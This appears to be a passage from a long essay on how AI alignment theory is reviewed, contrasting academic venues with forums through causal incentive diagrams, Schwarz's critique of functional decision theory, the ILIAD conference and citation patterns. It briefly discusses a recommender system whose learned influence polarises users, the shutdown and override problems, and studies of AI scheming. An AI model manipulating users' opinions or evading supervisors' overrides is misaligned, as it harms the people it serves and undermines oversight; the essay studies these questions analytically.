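The recommender that relies on past clicks polarises users only as long as polarising works, so its influence is goal-directed by the test in "Discovering Agents". The diagram misses this because it represents a single user, whose change of opinion cannot affect a prediction formula that the engineers have already fixed. The influence runs through training, since the way earlier users reacted shaped the formula. A mechanised graph shows it as a path between mechanisms. Here $H_2$ is the influenced opinion, *U* the predicted clicks and *D* the post:

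$$\tilde H_2 \rightarrow \tilde U \rightarrow \tilde D$$

Kenton and colleagues say that this casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis, and they name six papers that apply it. Everitt co-wrote four of those papers as well as "Discovering Agents", so this was partly a correction of his own work. They conclude that the analysis can be trusted only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow. To check this, an engineer would ask of each chance and utility node whether its function would change if another part of the system worked differently. A click predictor trained on past users would fail this check because its function would change.

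They consider the condition reasonable in many cases, because researchers often assume that mechanisms are independent. It is less reasonable when engineers learn part of the objective from people's past behaviour, which may include their reactions to an earlier version of the system. Kenton and colleagues suggest extending incentive analysis to dependent mechanisms, but leave this to future work.

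A referee could easily have missed the problem. The theorem was correct and the paper stated the requirement about original opinions, but a reader could not tell from the diagram whether a system met that requirement.

### Christiano's objection

In 2019, two years before "Agent Incentives" appeared at AAAI, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano privately raised another difficulty, about actor-critic learners. In these learners, the actor follows the critic's scores. Christiano described an apparently reasonable diagram that treats only the critic as an agent and the actor as part of its environment.

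Suppose that going left leads to a reward of 1 and going right leads to a reward of 3. The critic wants its score for the chosen action, *Y*, to match the actual reward, *R*, so its utility is

$$W = -(R - Y)^2.$$

In Christiano's diagram, the critic's scores affect *W* directly, but no path runs from the scores to *W* through the state of the world or the reward. The graphical criterion therefore finds no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward. That result is correct for the critic alone, which does equally well whether it correctly scores a left turn at 1 or a right turn at 3. But the trained system as a whole goes right because the reward there is higher. If someone swapped the rewards, the critic would learn new scores and the actor would start going left.

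Kenton and colleagues reply that their algorithms would reveal the missing agent. The actor's decision rule responds to changes in how its score is determined, so the actor belongs in the diagram as a second agent. The critic's rule responds to changes in how actions affect the state. The actor's rule responds to those changes only indirectly, through the critic's scores, so it does not respond if the critic's rule stays fixed.

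This corrects the diagram but doesn't fully answer the objection. The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues say that influence exerted jointly by two agents would need a new concept. They also offer a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and shows a single agent whose action affects the state and, through it, the reward. In this diagram, both the state and the reward meet the criterion for an incentive. But both diagrams describe the system accurately, and the main reason to prefer the coarser one here is that it gives the answer people already expected.

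They also redrew a diagram from Langlois and Everitt's paper on supervisors who override an agent's actions. The original had an information link from the override to the agent's policy, which a reader could take to mean that, before acting, the agent sees whether the supervisor has intervened. Langlois and Everitt meant that the policy may depend on how the supervisor *tends* to intervene. The new version shows this dependence as a link between mechanisms. Both diagrams that needed clarifying had appeared at AAAI in 2021.

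### A philosopher's referee report

Some agent foundations work has also passed academic review. TARK included a short version of the logical induction paper in 2017, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus", Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT). Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's longer paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, and he explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he recommended letting them resubmit it after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revisions.

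Schwarz, who works on decision theory, separates his reasons for thinking functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong from his reasons for not recommending the paper. In one of his examples against the theory, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in this situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", since you are already being blackmailed.

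In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have them. Agents who follow causal decision theory have better lives in this case. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents may do better over a lifetime in a world like ours, but says that a designer could get much the same benefit from a causal agent that cares about others or is too proud to give in to blackmail.

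None of this was grounds for rejection, according to Schwarz, who is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers. He expects a paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard. His main complaints were:

- **Two versions of the theory.** Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes ask what would happen if the agent took one box, and sometimes what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. These are different questions. If the agent can see that the box is empty, then by the normal rules of English she would get nothing by taking it.
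- **Impossible suppositions.** FDT asks what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output from the one it really has. Mathematicians reason from false assumptions to derive contradictions, and anything at all follows from a contradiction. Reasoning in that way, an agent could conclude both that the box would be full and that it would be empty.
- **An unsupported theorem.** Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the causal theory from simpler constraints on preference and belief. Schwarz doubts it. Joyce assumes that an act takes place whenever one supposes it, but if FDT recommends refusing blackmail, there will probably be no blackmail to refuse.
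- **A biased test.** They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all "fair" problems. Schwarz replies that their notion of fairness is tailored to FDT, and that a causal theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends on something outside the agent's control.
- **Missing literature.** Similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier go unmentioned.
- **Weak criticism of rivals.** They argue that an evidential agent who is certain of what she will do must do it, apparently because the value of any other act is undefined. Schwarz says that many people have rejected the assumption about undefined values. Demski and Garrabrant rely on a similar assumption in "Embedded Agency".

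The complaint about impossible suppositions concerns the missing logical graph, which Yudkowsky and Soares called an open problem. The referee and the authors therefore agreed that a central part of the theory was missing, but disagreed about how much the authors could claim without it. Schwarz's other complaints look more fixable. He thought a few more rounds of major revisions could probably have made the paper publishable, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions. He denied that the editors had rejected it because its authors were outsiders.

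### The replies

Forum readers mostly answered Schwarz's case against functional decision theory (FDT) and said much less about his reasons for rejecting the paper. In the LessWrong discussion *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one commenter objected to his suggestion that someone might punish FDT agents, arguing that someone could just as easily punish causal agents, so the example counts against neither theory.

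A commenter called dxu gave the most detailed defence. Suppose a reliable predictor pays you $500 if it predicts that you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The payment depends on a game that never takes place. Similarly, dxu argued, a person who seems to be facing a blackmailer may be only the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction. If she refuses to pay, she is probably hypothetical, and her refusal protects the real person.

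Another reader replied that if she might be a simulation in the blackmailer's mind, she could also have reason to refuse under causal decision theory, because refusing might cause the blackmailer to leave the real person alone. If the claim is instead that she might not exist at all, it needs a philosophical defence that Yudkowsky and Soares never gave in their paper. The reader thought it premature to say that the paper failed to persuade philosophers because their assumptions were rigid. Schwarz replied to dxu that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

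On Schwarz's blog, a commenter argued that the example about having children is impossible if every prediction is certain, because an ancestor with no such father to consider would have chosen not to have children and the family would have ended there. Schwarz replied that his examples all involve some uncertainty. He conceded that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but preferred to judge a theory by its results in a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. He acknowledged that he could not prove his test was better.

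The discussion continued on the forum. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an academic philosopher describes his post as sloppier than a philosophy paper and lacking in references, and warns that he is unlikely to have time for the comments. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the debate an impasse.

### What forum readers catch

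Comments can correct mistakes quickly. In the LessWrong discussion of Schwarz's post, a defender of FDT called the blackmail example logically impossible, because nobody would blackmail an agent that was sure to refuse. Another commenter checked Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and found that they first assume a perfect predictor but then extend their conclusion to an imperfect one. An FDT agent could therefore face blackmail. A defender accepted that other versions of the problem were possible, and added that the agent refuses only if its policy of refusing makes blackmail sufficiently less likely.

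In Schwarz's blackmail example, if paying means a loss of 1 and ruin a loss of 1,000, refusing is the better policy only when it makes blackmail more than a thousand times less likely. If the blackmailer's predictions were less accurate than that requires, an agent following FDT would pay.

Forum writers have also found problems in academic papers. Wentworth found problems with the 1970 good regulator theorem, and Carey found problems with the division of variables that "Discovering Agents" assumes in its proofs.

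Nobody on a forum has to read a post carefully, or at all. LessWrong partly makes up for this with an annual review that selects the posts that have held up best over time and features about fifty of them on the site. *Announcing ILIAD*, a 2024 post, was due to become eligible at the end of 2025, according to a notice on the post. The delay gives readers time to find out whether an idea was useful, and the review is meant to measure lasting value better than karma, the site's voting score. In 2021 a few forum members also tried writing structured peer reviews of individual posts.

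### Reviewed outlets in 2025 and 2026

ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment that began in Berkeley in 2024, has brought the two communities together. *Announcing ILIAD* lists Everitt as leader of a track on causal incentives and Wentworth as leader of another on how the various approaches fit together. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) announced the conference's first reviewed volume, which contains nine workshop papers. They were satisfied with the papers' quality but not with the reviewing, which took more than eight months. The organisers had assigned each submitting author two other papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

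For the second volume, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel set a two-month target and offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also planned to publish a "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper, telling potential readers what is worth knowing before they start. A conventional conference publishes only the decision to accept, so readers never learn which assumptions worried the referees.

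The organisers have since planned a permanent journal called *Alignment*. In *An Alignment Journal*, they say feedback on the forums is extremely uneven, with only the most popular work getting deep expert review. They also criticise machine learning conferences, where they think reviewers are rushed and give too much weight to short-term capabilities. At the second conference, in August 2025, the first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors' responses. The reviewer abstracts caused little conflict. Each paper cost about $850 to review, and the journal intends to pay considerably more, probably $500 to $2,000 per review.

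The journal will not allow authors to publish the same work in another journal or conference, which the ILIAD proceedings allow. It will therefore compete with established venues, some of which have become more receptive to alignment research. AAAI's 2026 conference had a special track on AI alignment, whereas in 2021 "Agent Incentives" appeared under philosophy and ethics. The third ILIAD conference took place in August 2026, and *Announcing ILIADIII* described it as an event where participants propose and lead their own sessions.

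### Proofs, assumptions and relevance

Academic review has been most useful to both groups for checking definite things, such as a proof or a claim to be first. It is less reliable for judging whether a model fits a real system. Researchers found the problem with the recommender by asking how someone would actually train the click predictor, and Christiano found his by applying the method to a familiar learning algorithm. Forum comments are better suited to such objections because anyone who knows a relevant system can raise one, but they are a poor substitute for a referee who has agreed to check every step.

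Relevance is harder to assess. A theorem may be correct and new without helping to make AI safe, and AAAI's general reviewers had little reason to reject a paper for that. Replying to a question under the ILIAD proceedings post, Riedel said the editors ask whether a paper is worth writing and whether at least a few researchers would find it significantly more useful than existing work. They will accept imperfect reviewing if the work would otherwise go unreviewed.

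This policy suits agent foundations, but it does not settle how to review work that has neither proofs nor experiments. A reader of the first announcement, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, and acknowledged that such work would be "especially hard for reviewers to judge". The organisers replied that they were still discussing the journal's scope.

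## Who cites each body of work, and does the venue explain the difference?

Academics have taken up both bodies of work, but largely in different fields. Researchers in machine learning and causality have extended the DeepMind theorems on world models, while philosophers have written about MIRI's shutdown problem and decision theory. It is much harder to establish which body of work gets more citations.

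### What the counts show

The best evidence would be a citation count for each main paper, from the same index on the same day. No such count was available for any of the eight works below. Most of them also exist in several versions, which an index may count separately:

| Work | Versions and close relatives |
|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | 2014 manuscript, AAAI workshop paper |
| *Logical Induction* | 2016 preprint, short version at TARK in 2017 |
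| *Functional Decision Theory* | 2017 preprint, related journal article in 2020 |
| *Embedded Agency* | 2018 forum text, hand-drawn version, 2019 preprint |
| *Understanding Agent Incentives* | 2019 preprint, later merged into *Agent Incentives* |
| *Agent Incentives* | 2021 AAAI paper, drawing on two preprints |
| *Discovering Agents* | 2022 preprint, 2023 journal article, abstract reprinted by AAAI in 2024 |
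| *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* | 2024 preprint, ICLR paper |

"Understanding Agent Incentives" and "Embedded Agency" are hard to compare by citations, although both became preprints in February 2019. The AAAI paper soon replaced "Understanding Agent Incentives" as the one to cite. Demski and Garrabrant had already released "Embedded Agency" on the forum in 2018, and they revised every version of it in August 2020.

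The only citation count for a single paper is early. A LessWrong reader looked up "Discovering Agents" on Semantic Scholar and found one paper citing it, Biehl and Virgo's work on interpreting systems as agents.

Citation totals for individual authors come from two different indexes. SciSpace gives undated figures for people who have written for MIRI, and Rankless' *Tom Everitt* gives figures for Everitt as of April 2025.

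| Author | Index | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | SciSpace | 8 | 759 | 95 |
| Andrew Critch | SciSpace | 34 | 291 | 9 |
| Nate Soares | SciSpace | 15 | 212 | 14 |
| Scott Garrabrant | SciSpace | 25 | 194 | 8 |
| Abram Demski | SciSpace | 16 | 161 | 10 |
| Jessica Taylor | SciSpace | 13 | 135 | 10 |
| Tom Everitt | Rankless | 16 | 135 | 8 |

On these figures, Everitt is cited no more than Taylor and less than Soares, but the comparison means very little. Rankless lists 16 papers by Everitt, although the working group's own list has 20 entries, most of which he co-wrote, and he had published with Hutter before the group existed. SciSpace wrongly lists Benja and Benya Fallenstein as two people, with 93 and 56 citations. It also doesn't show which papers were cited, so Yudkowsky's total could come mostly from work outside agent foundations.

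Rankless also lists the fields that cite Everitt most, including reinforcement learning in robotics and causal inference, but it gives the same fields and paper counts for the topics of his own work. This looks like one list used twice, so it is poor evidence about who cites him.

Even accurate citation totals would favour older papers. Suppose a paper from October 2014 gets 15 citations a year and one from February 2024 gets 60. In October 2026 the older paper would still be ahead, by about 180 to 160, although researchers were citing the newer one four times as often.

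### Who takes up the work

Some of the follow-up to "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" comes from its own authors. ML Anthology's publication list for Jonathan Richens includes two papers that he and Everitt published in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference, one on general agents and the other on the limits of predicting agents from behaviour. A raw citation count does not separate such papers from work by other researchers.

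But other people have also extended the result. Ceriscioli and Mohan's NeurIPS paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), proves that a robust agent must have learned a causal model even if its actions change its environment, a case the original theorem excluded. A factory robot that moves around and transforms products is one example. The paper also gives an algorithm that extracts this causal knowledge from an agent's optimal policies and can use causal facts the observer already has.

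The 2026 extension to partly hidden environments and Nayebi's UAI paper continue the same line of work, while the 2025 critique of MEG is a more hostile response to the group.

Agent foundations has more readers in philosophy, among them Thornley and Goldstein, who both took up the shutdown problem from "Corrigibility". Functional decision theory (FDT) also appears in economics. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a preprint in economic theory, compares FDT with causal and evidential decision theory and examines the implications for how FDT agents and humans behave.

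Some mathematicians have also read about logical induction on a group blog, which introduced it through a question in number theory, where people already use rules of thumb to assign probabilities to unproved statements. These examples are a small and unsystematic sample, but they show that agent foundations has readers beyond the forums.

### Citations between the two traditions

The causal group cites forum posts as ordinary sources. "Discovering Agents" cites four from the Alignment Forum. Kenton and colleagues list Flint's and Garrabrant's posts alongside books by Dennett and by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as earlier informal accounts of agents. "Human Control" draws on posts by Taylor and Turner, and both world-model papers cite posts by Wentworth.

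There are fewer clear examples of agent foundations work citing causal incentives research than of the reverse, partly because of timing. MIRI wrote its agenda in 2014, five years before the first paper on causal incentives. More recently, Altair's agent foundations fellowship produced *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*. The forum post "Discovering Agents", by Kenton and colleagues, also carries the agent foundations tag, along with "DeepMind" and "Causality".

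Citation indexes would miss much of this exchange. They mostly record papers citing other papers, so a journal citation adds little to Flint's count, and Altair's fellow adds nothing to Richens and Everitt's. They also miss influence through personal and working relationships. Carey worked at MIRI before he co-founded the causal group, and Garrabrant commented on the group's decision theory paper. Richens and David Abel, who worked together on the general agents paper, also co-wrote a 16-author NeurIPS 2025 paper on plasticity and empowerment in learning agents with well-known reinforcement learning researchers such as Doina Precup and Satinder Singh. If Precup or Singh later used an idea from the causal work, a citation might appear late or not at all.

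One such exchange took place publicly under the group's 2021 progress post on the forum. A causal inference researcher, whom the group addressed as Ilya, noticed their interest in policies that act along only some causal paths. He pointed them to two papers in the medical literature and to his own team's forthcoming UAI paper, which puts a causal model inside each state of a Markov decision process. The group replied that the second medical paper looked relevant to something they were working on in a very different context, and added "that's the benefit of speaking the same language!" At their request, he linked to a preliminary version of the UAI paper. He also warned that they couldn't use the methods in the second medical paper without addressing the problems raised in the first, unless their model was very simple.

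### Venue and its rivals

It is tempting to conclude that the causal work reached specialists because it appeared at AAAI and UAI. The trouble is that the causal group differs from MIRI in several other ways at once. It has DeepMind's name and resources, it uses a formalism that many people already know, and it asks narrower questions. The useful cases are those where these advantages come apart:

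| | Reviewed journal or conference | Preprint or forum |
|---|---|---|
| **With DeepMind authors** | *Agent Incentives*, *Robust Agents* | *Understanding Agent Incentives*, *Characterising Decision Theories* |
| **Without DeepMind authors** | Levinstein and Soares, Critch | *Functional Decision Theory*, *Embedded Agency* |

Comparing works within a row would test the effect of venue, and comparing them within a column would test the effect of DeepMind. For example, if venue matters most to philosophers, they should cite the journal article on FDT far more than the longer preprint. The journal article, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), gives new counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory and presents FDT as the solution to both sets. This comparison still needs citation counts for the two papers.

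The economics preprint on FDT dates from 6 May 2020, the same month as the *Journal of Philosophy* issue containing Levinstein and Soares's article, so publication there can hardly have prompted the preprint. Yudkowsky and Soares's preprint had been public since 2017, and the journal article had already been presented at a workshop on formal epistemology.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" also spread before its conference, ICLR, took place. In February 2024, Marco (2024) recommended it on the mailing list of a society for imprecise probability as "really cool and fundamental". He linked to the preprint, which was new that month, and didn't mention ICLR. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen an important machine learning paper on Twitter by the time it is presented at a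 conference.

DeepMind gives its researchers publicity and paid time to write. It published an article about "Discovering Agents" on its website on 18 August 2022, the same day Kenton and colleagues posted their summary on the forum. According to Transformer, places like DeepMind offered safety researchers more resources, dedicated research time and prestige than universities could. The difference in pay can also be large, as the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

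DeepMind's name is a weaker explanation for reception on the forum, where the summary of "Discovering Agents" had 26 points and five comments about three years later. It also cannot account for all of the group's output, since many members were at universities. Working for a company can also restrict what researchers publish. Transformer reports that from about 2022 companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their control over what staff could publish, though the causal group kept publishing.

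The exchange with Ilya took place on a forum, so it is better evidence that Pearl's formalism explains the difference than that venue does. He could see at once how the group's work related to his own, and the group could use his suggestions. The independent proofs of the completeness result also show that some specialists already cared about the group's questions.

MIRI had fewer such readers partly because its agenda deliberately avoided topics with an active community. Agent foundations work that did connect with an existing field found outlets there. Levinstein and Soares were writing for philosophers who had argued about Newcomb's problem for fifty years. MIRI's publication list also includes an article by Andrew Critch in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, on a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources and how it can be used to get programs to cooperate. The article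 first circulated as a preprint in 2016, three years before the journal published it.

Another possible explanation is that the questions in causal incentive research are easier. A diagram with fixed variables and a single decision allows complete proofs, and other researchers can extend a proof by relaxing one assumption, as Ceriscioli and Mohan did. It is much less clear what would count as extending "Embedded Agency". This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, because an established formalism often makes a question tractable. But difficulty alone doesn't put specialists off, since logical induction was a hard problem and still interested mathematicians once Garrabrant and colleagues had stated it precisely.

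The shared formalism probably explains more of the difference than the venue does. It also partly determines the venue, since conferences tend to accept work written in their field's usual terms. Submitting to AAAI may still have led the group to state exactly how its results related to older ones, making the paper easier for specialists to find and use.

### Krueger's case for writing papers

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued on LessWrong in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities should publish more in academic venues. According to Transformer, he usually heard three reasons for not doing so: the researchers were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. He added in the discussion that his point wasn't specific to machine learning,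 and that he thought it would usually be worth engaging with any academic community where the work could fit.

A researcher who applied neuroscience to AI safety gave the fullest reply. He had been working full time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper on alignment, and had no plans to start. He divided the work into figuring things out, explaining them to people already worried about AI, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. He thought that, for some projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would at least halve the time left for the first two, and could also change what people chose to work on. He also thought safety researchers employed by computer science departments would keep explaining the work to machine learning researchers anyway.

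He also denied that papers were the best way to reach academics. He wrote blog posts for neuroscientists and emailed them for comments when he discussed their work. He believed that far more of them knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time writing papers. Some had told him that he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read their paper closely.

Another participant, who wrote for both journals and forums, answered that this researcher was unusually proactive. Most people don't email strangers, and those without a doctorate need a record that outsiders can recognise. He made two further arguments:

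- **Publication is a public good.** Most of the benefit goes to readers, so a researcher who weighs only the personal costs and benefits will publish too little.
- **Forum writers can misjudge their own progress.** Some of what they take for progress would fail at a journal because it repeats work they don't know about or because they haven't thought it through.

The neuroscience researcher thought the public-good argument was wrong about the incentives. Papers bring grants, jobs and status, so academics often publish too much, for example by splitting one result into several papers. But he accepted that someone whose money and status came entirely from the safety community would have little reason to write for anyone else. That describes many people in agent foundations better than academics, so the argument seems right for them.

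There is also evidence for the second argument, such as Schwarz's complaint about missing literature. A self-described outsider in the same discussion saw "breath-taking ignorance of existing work" on the forum. His example was a series of posts that applied the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models as though nobody had thought of it before.

The two sides came closest to agreeing on preprints, which are easier for academics to cite than forum posts and take much less time than peer review. The advocate of journals suggested posting a preprint, submitting it for the referees' comments, and then deciding whether the remaining work was worthwhile. This wouldn't help people who have never learned to write a paper, but he thought experienced colleagues could teach them.

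### Hadfield-Menell and Habryka on CIRL

Academics who try to reach the forum have had problems too. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, argued on Twitter that LessWrong seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. He said that when an economist posted a theoretical paper on alignment, readers attacked its assumptions and ignored what followed from them, and that as far as he knew the economist never worked on alignment again. He wouldn't name the economist, so nobody could check the story. He then turned to his own work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

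In CIRL, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility while learning what she values. Hadfield-Menell said he had meant it as a language for stating one class of alignment problems precisely and comparing proposals. Forum readers treated it as a proposed solution and explained why it failed. He thought it would have been better to accept that uncertainty about goals was important but insufficient, and then study how AI systems should handle that uncertainty.

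Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the site had given CIRL more attention than it deserved, with over 100 posts and at least 500 comments. He had spent more than 50 hours on it. He agreed that the original paper was measured, but said that Hadfield-Menell's co-author Stuart Russell had publicly promoted the idea as a solution. In Habryka's view, Russell never answered a central objection, that a robot that had learned all it could about a person's values would have no further reason to defer to that person. Habryka added that Hadfield-Menell was criticising a site where he had apparently never tried to explain his view.

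Hadfield-Menell answered that he had explained it in person to many LessWrong users, and saw no reason to post where prominent members were hostile to academics. He said academics judge a paper by its contents, regardless of what its authors say elsewhere. Lawrence Chan, a former student at Russell's research centre, partly supported both men. Hadfield-Menell had explained his reading of CIRL to him around 2017, but Chan never wrote it up. Rohin Shah had made the same point in a forum sequence, with little effect. Chan thought the centre had not tried very hard to communicate, and that MIRI had been uncharitable.

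Habryka's numbers show that the forum did not ignore CIRL, but they don't refute the complaint that readers had misunderstood its purpose. Hadfield-Menell overstated his case when he said that Ryan Carey's paper on CIRL wouldn't pass peer review anywhere. He seems to have meant Carey's 2018 paper on incorrigibility, which a conference had published.

The causal group claims that its diagrams are a language for describing problems, much as Hadfield-Menell claims for CIRL. Its members have had a friendlier reception, likely in part because they make the claim on the forum themselves. Everitt and his colleagues post there, answer questions about equilibria and reflexes, and concede points in exchanges that no academic venue could have given them.

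### Criticism of the field's insularity

Transformer's article extends the complaint to AI safety research in general. It describes a small community, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members often share funders, homes and social lives. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on the transition to advanced AI, and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article acknowledges. The article warns that a few ideas could come to dominate and that agreement within the group could be mistaken for evidence.

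Most of the article's examples come from experimental work. Specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the internal workings of language models rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. Other researchers compare studies of scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, with ape language research from 50 years ago. They think investigators in both fields were prone to see what they expected. Proofs leave less room for this kind of bias, although it can affect the choice of what to prove just as easily.

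The article also describes why people avoid academic review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to spend on writing. These are good reasons for a team testing the latest model to publish quickly. They apply less well to agent foundations, where people were still responding to "Corrigibility" a decade after it appeared. Someone with very short timelines might still prefer to spend the months on research, but would then have to explain why slow theoretical work is the best use of that time.

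The forums also have barriers. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Krueger has written that some claims once popular on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss its users as overconfident beginners, so the academics best able to correct mistakes may be the least willing to earn membership.

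Personal contacts also make recruitment easier. Altair told Transformer that when he was choosing people for Dovetail, a new research team, it was much simpler to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. The causal group grew out of the same network, and its members didn't have to leave it to write for academic readers.
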